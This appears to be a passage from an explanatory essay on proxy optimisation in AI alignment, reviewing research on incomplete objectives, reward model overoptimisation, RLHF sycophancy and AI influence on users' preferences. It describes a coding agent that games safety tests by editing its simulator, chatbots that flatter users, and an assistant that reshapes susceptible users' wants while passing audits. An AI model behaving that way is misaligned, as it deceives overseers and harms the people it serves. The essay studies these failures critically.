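The example is artificial, since the planner's one error falls on the worst plan. But a real planner also has the disadvantage that its data come from plans people have tried, while its search can include untried plans. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the general problem that optimising a proxy can weaken or break the correlation that made the proxy useful, especially as the optimisation becomes more powerful.

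### Objectives that leave something out

The damage an error does depends on the kind of error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit something people care about. In its model, people value a fixed list of attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot is given an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective for as long as it can.

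Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to. (Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" would count as engagement quality.)

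Suppose the four levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system moves resources into revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four levels are 5. The objective can still rise, so the system continues until the levels are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which total 14.1. People are now worse off than at the start, although any check during the first half of the process would have shown that the objective was working. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in systems trained against models of human judgement.

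The two zeros arise because the robot can raise its score whenever an omitted attribute is above its lowest level. It reduces that attribute a little and spends the freed resources on an attribute in the objective. The robot therefore reaches its final state only when every omitted attribute is as low as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which a robot with an incomplete objective will eventually push people's utility below a given level, however low. The first is that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or worse than that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good is compact.) This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as people get more of it. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall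 far enough. The theorem applies whichever attributes the objective mentions and whatever method of optimisation the robot uses.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is the wrong condition. In the paper's example, the value of a state is the sum of two attributes, happiness and beauty. Neither can go below zero, and each extra unit takes twice the resources of the one before. The best achievable state has about 3.3 units of each, for a total of 6.6. If the objective includes only happiness, the process ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A world that started with 3 units of each falls from 6 to 4.25. But a world that started with 2 units of each improves slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because it had less beauty to lose. Compactness holds in both cases, so the council can't use it to predict whether its planner will make things worse.

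Neth also finds compactness too demanding, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail even if there is such a limit. Neth's Actual Balance condition is easier to apply. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have. The council could debate whether the condition holds without any mathematics. If residents have friendships, and no affordable number of parks and buses would make up for losing them all, then a planner whose objective ignores friendship will do harm if it optimises for long enough.

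Neth's theorems, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, don't establish how long a proxy can improve people's lives before it fails. That may be years, and the council could reasonably use the proxy in the meantime if it had some way to notice when the proxy began to fail.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, suitable gains in the objective are real gains. Alternatively, people can replace the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. As Neth points out, the second remedy requires people to track the very attributes they may have left out because they couldn't measure them. But measuring them can be worth a large sacrifice. In the example with happiness and beauty, the proxy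 ends up 2.4 units short of the best state, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 units to find out the true utility function and maximise that.

### Objectives that are almost right

Neth acknowledges that a proxy can go wrong in ways other than omission. For example, an objective can include everything people care about but weight those things wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They suppose that researchers can guarantee, before releasing an AI agent, that its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and ask whether an agent with disastrous values could still pass.

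In one version, the test guarantees that the agent cares about every attribute that humans care about and always prefers more of each. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its owners hope for a compromise, but the agent may value an extra meal so highly, relative to satisfaction, that it buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction completely. The test does guarantee that the agent ends up in an efficient state, where no attribute can be increased without reducing another. But some of these states may still be terrible, and Cross and colleagues prove that for any one of them, there is an agent that passes the test and heads for it.

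Another version needs no attributes. The world has a finite number of possible states, |X|, and humans give each a value between 0 and 1. The researchers have a test which guarantees that the agent disagrees with humans about at most a certain fraction of states. Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic if unlimited optimisation for them would lead to the worst state by human standards, from any starting point and by any method. If humans regard no state as perfect, an agent with catastrophic values can pass the test whenever the permitted fraction is 1/|X| or more. That fraction amounts to a single state, so the test is safe only if it allows no disagreement.

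For example, an agent might control a separate switch for each of two trains approaching a railway junction. The humans want both trains to go straight on. They would accept a delay if one turns, but their priority is to avoid the crash that follows if both turn.

| Setting of the switches | Result | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | No delay | 0.9 | 0.9 |
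| Only train 2 turns | Delay | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | Longer delay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | Crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four states, including the best one, but it will still crash the trains. With 20 switches there would be 2^20 (about a million) states, and an agent could be right about all but one and still choose the worst.

The test can be looser if humans regard some states as perfect. To be catastrophic, an agent must then misjudge every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one, because otherwise it might stop at a perfect state. If humans regarded 100 states in 1,000 as perfect and divided the rest into at least two levels, the threshold would rise from 1 misjudged state to 101, or about 10%. This seems to favour objectives with a point at which things are good enough. But passing even the stricter test rules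 out only total catastrophe, so an agent that passes could still do considerable harm.

In the last version, states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box, and no test of this kind is strict enough. The researchers may ignore small disagreements between the agent and humans and require larger ones to be rarer than some threshold. However low they set that threshold, an agent could pass while rating the worst possible state and those close to it highly, as long as that range of states is small enough and the agent agrees closely with humans elsewhere.

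These are existence theorems, and they don't show that training would produce such an agent. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the values they construct are not especially natural, and that estimating a probability would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. A preference for simple functions might make spikes rare, but how rare depends on what counts as simple. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that research on badly specified objectives can establish particular ways for systems to fail without establishing a probability of extinction.

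Spikes also occur in real learned functions. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would get high scores from image classifiers. They found many that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that the classifiers identified as familiar objects with almost complete confidence. The same classifiers did well on ordinary photographs. This suggests that a learned function can be accurate on ordinary cases and wildly wrong about cases found by searching for high scores, though it doesn't show that a planner's worst overestimates will fall on the worst plans, as they do in the theorem.

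### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse the average case rather than the worst case. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, and assume the agent understands its environment well enough to find whatever scores highest. They ask how much information about the designers' preferences the objective must contain for the result to be acceptable on average.

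They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, which is probably disastrous for everyone else. Outcomes are catastrophic if their average value falls below a threshold between these two. On this account, the danger comes from competence, since an incompetent agent with a bad objective achieves little.

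One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores improve, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. The designers could easily rule out this trick after seeing it, but they can't list every such trick in advance.

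The theorem gives a minimum number of bits, equal to the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. This second factor appears because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so designers need to list enough alternatives that the agent can probably achieve one of them.

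The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In a simple version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, the designers want a 99% chance of a safe one, and the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to achieve any given outcome. The minimum is then about 6.5 bits times a billion, or 0.8 gigabytes, which is less than many people's photo collections. If safe outcomes are instead so rare that picking one out takes a terabyte, the scale Marklund and colleagues have in mind for the coding agent, the minimum is about a billion terabytes. The important question is therefore how rare acceptable outcomes are among those a powerful agent could bring about, which the theorem doesn't determine.

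The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. This is a strange assumption about human preferences, because it means that learning that a blackout in January is bad would teach the agent nothing about a blackout in February. Marklund and colleagues try to relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups and giving every outcome in a group the same value. They argue that the minimum stays just as high if the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. This seems doubtful for broad groups, because a capable agent could nearly always achieve some outcome in which the lights stay on. On the other hand, the outcomes in such a broad group wouldn't all have the same value, since the agent could keep the lights on by means that everyone would hate. The real minimum for human preferences could be far below the theorem's figure, and nobody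 has calculated it.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Suppose an agent pursues a higher score, but there is a limit on how far it may depart from a harmless default way of behaving. Even if its objective contains very little information about people's preferences, the agent can do better than the default when the limit is set correctly. If the limit is zero, the agent does nothing useful, and if it is too high, the agent causes the catastrophe in the earlier theorem. The law requires only that some default behaviours are better than others.

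Goldilocks' law, like the results of Cross and colleagues, is an existence theorem. It proves that a good objective and a good setting exist for any amount of information, but it doesn't show how to find them, and the improvement might be tiny. Anyone who dismisses the spike in an agent's values as a mathematical curiosity can't consistently rely on Goldilocks' law.

The pessimistic theorem has two further limits when applied to current systems. It covers an objective that the designers fix before the agent learns about its environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect an agent that keeps learning from people to do better. Developers also often train a model for a limited time and then freeze it. A frozen model is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it might behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave that case to future work.

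### Other people's values

In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith questions why the argument that small errors in an objective are dangerous should apply only to machines. The usual argument from extremal Goodhart is that two sets of values may agree on familiar cases but diverge under extreme optimisation, so that the best possible world by one standard is no better than a random world by the other. This argument does not depend on AI and applies to any two sets of values that differ, including those of different people.

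Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to railway lines that share a track through part of a city but end up on opposite sides of it. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but their ideal universes have almost nothing in common. Accounts of welfare diverge in the same way. A hedonist and an objective list theorist would both fund the debt-advice office, but only the hedonist has no objection in principle to moving the whole town into experience machines. Some of Carlsmith's own friends would accept a future of that kind, which Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks would have lost nearly everything of value.

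The argument can even give a person reason to distrust their future self, since reading a book or falling in love might alter their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks that a great many people, given such power, would produce a future far better than a random one. If so, the argument must be wrong or incomplete. One possibility is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, though Carlsmith regards this as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Another is that people's selfish wants would level off once they had plenty, which would leave room for everyone else's. But Carlsmith points out that if levelling off would make human values safer, designers could try to give an AI system values that level off too.

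One objection to the fragility argument is that it proves too much, and that roughly right values would lead to a roughly good future. That may hold for some of the differences between people's values, and Carlsmith suggests that studying those differences could show how worrying the argument is for AI. The objection would not help the council much, because its planner's objective is a survey score, which differs from any resident's values more than most residents' values differ from each other's.

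The other response is to accept that the argument applies to humans too. On this view, a mayor who could rebuild the town without limit, with no one able to object, would be dangerous even with a sincere and thoughtful theory of welfare. Actual mayors have budgets, opponents and elections, so the differences between their values and their residents' rarely reach the extremes where the argument applies. This response seems the better guide for the council because it can be used without settling how different the planner's values are from the residents'. The council need only recognise that the planner would search harder than any mayor could, using an objective that everyone knows is an approximation.

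## AI trained on people's approval, and how it changes what they want

The town planner searches for plans that score well on a survey, whereas much of a chatbot's objective comes from the approval of people who read its replies. Approval is easy to collect, and it covers qualities that nobody could write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear. It is an unusual proxy because a system trained to raise it talks to the people who give it, and may change what they approve of.

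### From ratings to an objective

Suppose the council's debt-advice office puts a chatbot on its website. The developer starts with a language model that already writes fluent replies and trains it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, a rater compares two possible replies to a debtor's question and picks the better one.

Raters can't judge the millions of replies that training will produce, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives every reply a score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard version, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

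chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose each one. If one response scores a point higher, the predicted chance that a rater will choose it is 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The chatbot then practises writing replies that get high scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the original language model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the chatbot's replies are exactly as likely as before and grows as the probabilities change. The full objective is the average score minus a penalty weight times the divergence.

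One variation is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates n replies to each question and shows the user the one with the highest score. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. Some developers replace the raters with an AI judge, in which case the scores won't reflect problems the judge fails to notice.

RLHF is popular because it works. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites an early result in which raters preferred an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 175 billion parameters and no RLHF. But the training objective is still a prediction of which reply a rater would pick after reading it, and it doesn't measure later outcomes, such as whether a debtor is still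 in debt a year later.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

A reward model makes errors, and a chatbot trained to raise its score will learn to exploit some of them. Measuring the damage with human ratings is expensive, because people would have to judge huge numbers of replies at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model in place of human raters. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as correct by definition. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a chatbot against each small model, and scored the chatbot's replies with the gold model.

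The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = a / 2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully on n up to 60,000, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

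Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

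The optimiser's curse in its simplest form can't explain this fall in the gold score. If the small model's errors follow a bell curve and are independent of true quality, the expected gold score rises by k points for every one-point rise in the small model's score, where k is the same fraction that shrinks the planner's estimates. Since k is positive, replies with higher scores would always be better on average. So either the errors had some other pattern, such as heavy tails, or another kind of Goodhart failure was at work. For example, the search may have moved on to replies unlike any in the comparisons.

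*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting for the length of replies did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as the recurring pattern in real training runs, where the training score looks good while results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

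Wang and colleagues go further and call the eventual drop a "structural guarantee". That seems too strong. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n sampling against it does no harm. Rising performance doesn't rule out harm, either. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on learned visual scores, describes cases in which the robot's success rate rises while one specific kind of failure becomes more common.

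The most recent measurements concern how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, in a simplified model, that the gain in gold score can never exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

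where σ is the standard deviation of gold scores, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that could answer a given question. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Five hundred times as much data buys 37% more. As with the planner's proposals, the highest of many random draws rises only slowly as the list grows.

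The experiments fitted the theory well. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve accounted for 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well there, and slightly worse for the larger models. The practical advice is to let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who doubles the data can safely optimise only a little harder.

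Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. All the experiments with gold models measure how far a reward model departs from the judge it imitates, so a perfect copy of the judge would pass them all, even if the judge approved of things that were bad for people. That gap between approval and welfare matters most here, and no number of comparisons would close it.

### Flattery without prediction errors

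Like the hospital software that predicted costs accurately, a reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly and still do harm if raters tend to prefer the wrong thing.

Longer replies are a mild example. Raters find complicated answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Wang and colleagues cite research in which replies grew longer during training, and length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. Sycophancy is a more serious example. Anderson and colleagues define it as unjustified agreement or endorsement, which includes affirming a person's view of their situation when the evidence is weak or their plan is risky.

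In an invented example, a debtor asks a chatbot whether to clear a credit card with a payday loan. The chatbot can warn against the idea or praise it, and before training it praises such ideas 20% of the time. Raters slightly prefer the praise, choosing it in 55% of comparisons, so a reward model that matches their preferences exactly scores it log(55/45), or about 0.2 points, higher. Training rewards high scores but penalises departures from the chatbot's original behaviour. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e to the power (score / penalty weight), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot now praises bad ideas 65% of the time, and with a weight of 0.05, it does so 93% of the time. Optimisation can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into something close to a rule, even when the reward model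 has no error.

There is some evidence that training on people's approval makes models more sycophantic. Wang and colleagues report research in which sycophancy increased during RLHF, and a test of twelve leading models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic. They suggest that larger models are better at inferring what a user already believes. *CriticHack* mentions a 2026 analysis in which Shapira and co-authors predicted that training on preferences would amplify sycophancy, and confirmed the direction of the effect under best-of-n sampling.

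The best-known case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made it too flattering. Anderson and colleagues take OpenAI's rollbacks as a sign that sycophancy is not a rare accident. A withdrawn update shows that a leading developer can release a sycophantic model without meaning to, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens. Users later complained that a newer model seemed cold. Complaints are approval data too, and a developer who simply follows them may swing between flattery and aloofness without finding out which serves people better.

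Anderson and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng and co-authors, who found that sycophantic models made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the model. They also cite work by Luettgau and co-authors, in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. Press reports of users whose delusions deepened over days of affirming conversation are more alarming, but they can't establish how common such cases are or what would have happened without the chatbot. Dependence also complicates approval, because if talking to a chatbot makes someone want to talk to it more, the chatbot has partly caused their later approval.

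### Alice's diet

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a hypothetical woman with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it will go against something she asked for.

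The problem is worse if the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Suppose Alice is more satisfied when the assistant soothes her worries about her health than when it urges her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling perfectly content. Alice might have found this outcome horrifying at the start.

Standard reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function, so it can't represent an assistant changing what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the assistant's actions change that state. The same person can then score the same meal differently in different cognitive states. The researchers call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to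 every cognitive state the person could reach.

In an invented example, one week of reassurance turns Alice from worried to soothed, and she stays soothed as long as the reassurance continues.

| What happens that week | Worried Alice's score | Soothed Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement and healthy food | 2 | −3 |
| Reassurance and fast food | −5 | 6 |
| No assistant | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant maximises the total of Alice's weekly scores. Ten weeks of encouragement add up to 20. Ten weeks of reassurance add up to −5 + 9 × 6 = 49, so the assistant reassures her. It would choose encouragement if it planned two weeks ahead (4 against 1), but reassurance if it planned three weeks ahead (7 against 6). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for situations with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score can be higher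 after the change than it could ever be without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

Now add a second user, Omar, who has the same worries but can't be talked out of them. Reassurance would score −5 with him every week, so the assistant does best by encouraging him to eat well. If it can tell the two users apart, it scores highest by reassuring only the people who will come to like reassurance. An auditor who tested the assistant only with users like Omar would find nothing wrong. This follows from how the objective is calculated. Experiments would have to show whether a real chatbot learns to pick out susceptible users.

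### Which self counts?

Adding up Alice's weekly scores rewards the assistant for changing Alice so that she is easier to please. The method seems fair because it lets Alice judge each week as she lives through it, and recommendation systems trained on clicks do something close to this. Carroll and colleagues examine this objective and seven alternatives, and find that all eight fail in some cases.

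One alternative lets the final Alice judge the whole period, on the grounds that people see more clearly in hindsight. This removes the only protection worried Alice had. Soothed Alice gives all ten weeks a 6, including the week the assistant changed her mind, for a total of 60. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

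Letting the initial Alice judge everything gives the answer most people would probably want here, since she scores encouragement at 20 and reassurance at −50, but it does badly in other cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even though he would have come to question them. They also adapt Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes pushes him to become one, and keeps pushing him after he finds that he hates the life.

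The assistant could defer to the person Alice would have become without it. This avoids freezing her in her current state, but it gives up on helping her improve in ways she would not have managed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or therapist. It also does not help the poet, whose ambition would have survived without any assistant. A stricter rule forbids the assistant from altering how a person's preferences develop at all. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the assistant could obey this rule only by doing nothing.

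A developer could instead make the assistant short-sighted, so that it never plans to change anyone. If it planned only one week ahead, it would encourage Alice, because while she is worried she scores encouragement at 2 and reassurance at −5. But a short-sighted system will also serve clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

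Designers could also pick one self as the correct one, such as Alice with full information and no biases. They would then have to decide which self that is, much as the town planner's designers had to choose an account of welfare. Even a good choice can backfire, as with the poet, because giving a person what that self wants may turn them into someone else.

The most cautious objective allows the assistant to act only if every self that Alice could become would prefer that action to having no assistant. Soothed Alice objects to encouragement and worried Alice objects to reassurance, so the assistant does nothing, although Alice asked for help. The rule seems too generous to soothed Alice, who can veto encouragement even though she will never exist unless the assistant creates her.

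The table gives no grounds for discounting soothed Alice as a product of the assistant's manipulation. Suppose Alice is dangerously underweight and afraid of food, and the reassurance comes from a treatment programme. The scores could be exactly the same, but soothed Alice would be the one who had recovered. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and conclude that the right objective may be impossible to identify from the mathematics alone. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self counts.

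Their model can't directly represent what people want to happen to their own preferences. This matters particularly for Alice, because her first request, to refuse what she might ask for later, was that kind of wish. An assistant that could record it would have at least some evidence about which changes to her preferences she would regard as her own.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further, arguing that governing AI's influence on preferences should be the central aim of alignment. They review research showing that preferences change with age, hunger and the wording of a question, and that people value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. They hold that no interaction design is neutral. This is a problem for any rule that compares the assistant's effect with that of doing nothing, because a person who closes one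 app usually opens another. They would judge influence by whether the resulting preferences are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These tests are sensible, but somebody has to apply them, and Alice, once soothed, might well endorse her current state on reflection.

### Unstable judgements about kidneys

People's judgements also shift when no AI is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain, their past drinking and their time on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the features in a different order so that participants wouldn't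 recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time. Their answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the trade-offs were harder. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. The weights barely changed for some people but shifted considerably between sessions for others.

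This unsteadiness made people's answers harder for AI models to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady in both their answers and their weights than for the 147 who were steady in both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everybody's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors than the individual models in every group. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because a model that always predicts a person's usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time if the person gives a different answer 20% of the time. But in three of the four tests, error rates for the unsteady group also rose significantly as more questions passed since training.

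It isn't clear what an AI system should do about this. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers deserve more weight, or they may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers do. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

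The study is limited because its participants were not doctors and no patient's life depended on their answers. But if a tenth of someone's moral judgements change within two weeks anyway, a before-and-after survey of chatbot users is weak evidence of AI's influence on their preferences unless it has a comparison group. Random inconsistency in ratings is mostly a reason to collect more comparisons. When Aouad and colleagues randomised their labels so that about a third were reversed, the gold score still grew with more data in roughly the predicted way. If a person has really changed their mind, however, averaging their old and new answers may describe a view they never held.

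### Training for wellbeing instead

To show why their opt-in wellbeing mode would need different training, Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking whether an ambiguous message means someone likes them. The comforting answer ("they're probably just busy") may be fine once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this repetition.

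They suggest three kinds of training signal, at very different costs. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty or consider the other person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes people care about. A more expensive method trains a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The most expensive ranks whole conversations higher if they led to less regret or greater clarity. To learn the results, developers would contact willing users days or weeks later, and studies could use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

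Critics might object that such follow-ups would be noisy, sparse and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy, but reply that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a fair answer to defenders of the status quo, but it doesn't show that the new measures would be good enough to optimise.

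The work of Aouad and colleagues offers some encouragement about sparseness. By their formula, falling from 300,000 comparisons to 600 lowers the best possible gain by only about a quarter. A few thousand careful follow-ups might therefore be worth more than they seem, provided developers optimised against them gently. (Far fewer might be useless, given the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found.)

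In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal for long-term studies of whether an assistant helps a person grow or makes them dependent. They complain that existing benchmarks of flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers. Because long-term data are hard to collect, they also propose early indicators, such as changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, and whether the user both finishes a task and becomes better able to do it alone next time. The last is attractive because it doesn't depend on the user's approval. The debt office could check whether people who had used its chatbot could later draw up a budget without it.

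To keep AI humble, Anderson and colleagues rely mainly on the user, who would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, get a brief reason whenever it disagrees, and be free to overrule it. They would also repeat the same tests after every major update to check whether the model had become more flattering. Laukkonen and colleagues want the model itself to express uncertainty, bring out trade-offs and invite reflection, because "a system that always appears certain becomes an authority". They add that such systems are less vulnerable to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a score, but support this only with earlier papers by some of the same researchers. A chatbot could easily learn to sound uncertain if raters liked it, while still being trained as if the score were exact.

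Alice's case is a problem for both proposals too. Regret is judged by the person the user has become, and Alice, once soothed, has no regrets. A longer horizon gives an assistant less reason to use clickbait but more reason to change what a person wants. Stated goals give some protection, since Alice could have recorded hers while she was still worried. But Anderson and colleagues rightly let users change their goals, and the assistant may have influenced the change. So besides measuring satisfaction, a follow-up survey would have to cover whether people still hold the goals they started with and, if not, what changed their minds.

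## What consent adds to a prediction of benefit

A follow-up survey records what people think of a change after it happens. A planner could also ask them beforehand, and their answers would matter in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One of the town planner's proposals was to send visitors to isolated pensioners. Suppose it predicts that weekly visits would improve the life of Walter, a widower who rarely goes out, but Walter says no. His refusal is evidence against the prediction. Say the planner had put the chance that visits would help him at 80%, and that 10% of the people whom visits help refuse them at first, compared with 60% of the people whom they don't help. The chance then falls to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%, so the planner should now doubt its proposal.

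Consent can also determine what the council has the authority to do to Walter, even if the prediction is right. Most people would object to a visitor who let herself into his flat with a spare key, however much he turned out to enjoy her company. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, makes a similar distinction between two arguments against paternalism. One is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run. The other is that it violates a right of autonomy, whether or not the consequences are good.

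Real planners are never certain, so the two roles of consent usually support the same decision. The difference becomes clear with a hypothetical planner that can predict every outcome with certainty. It would know how much Walter will resent being overruled and that he will be better off anyway, so his refusal would give it no new information. If the council still has a reason to stay out of his flat, consent must do more than improve predictions.

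### Mill's two arguments

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends people's freedom to run their own lives so long as they don't harm others. One of its arguments is that the most ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and may not fit the individual even when they are true. The planner's estimate for Walter is a presumption of this kind, an average over pensioners who resemble him in the council's records. Mill thought the strongest argument against the public interfering with purely personal conduct was that it would probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

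This argument depends on who is more likely to be right, so it does not protect Walter from a planner that knows everything. It would also gradually weaken as forecasts improved.

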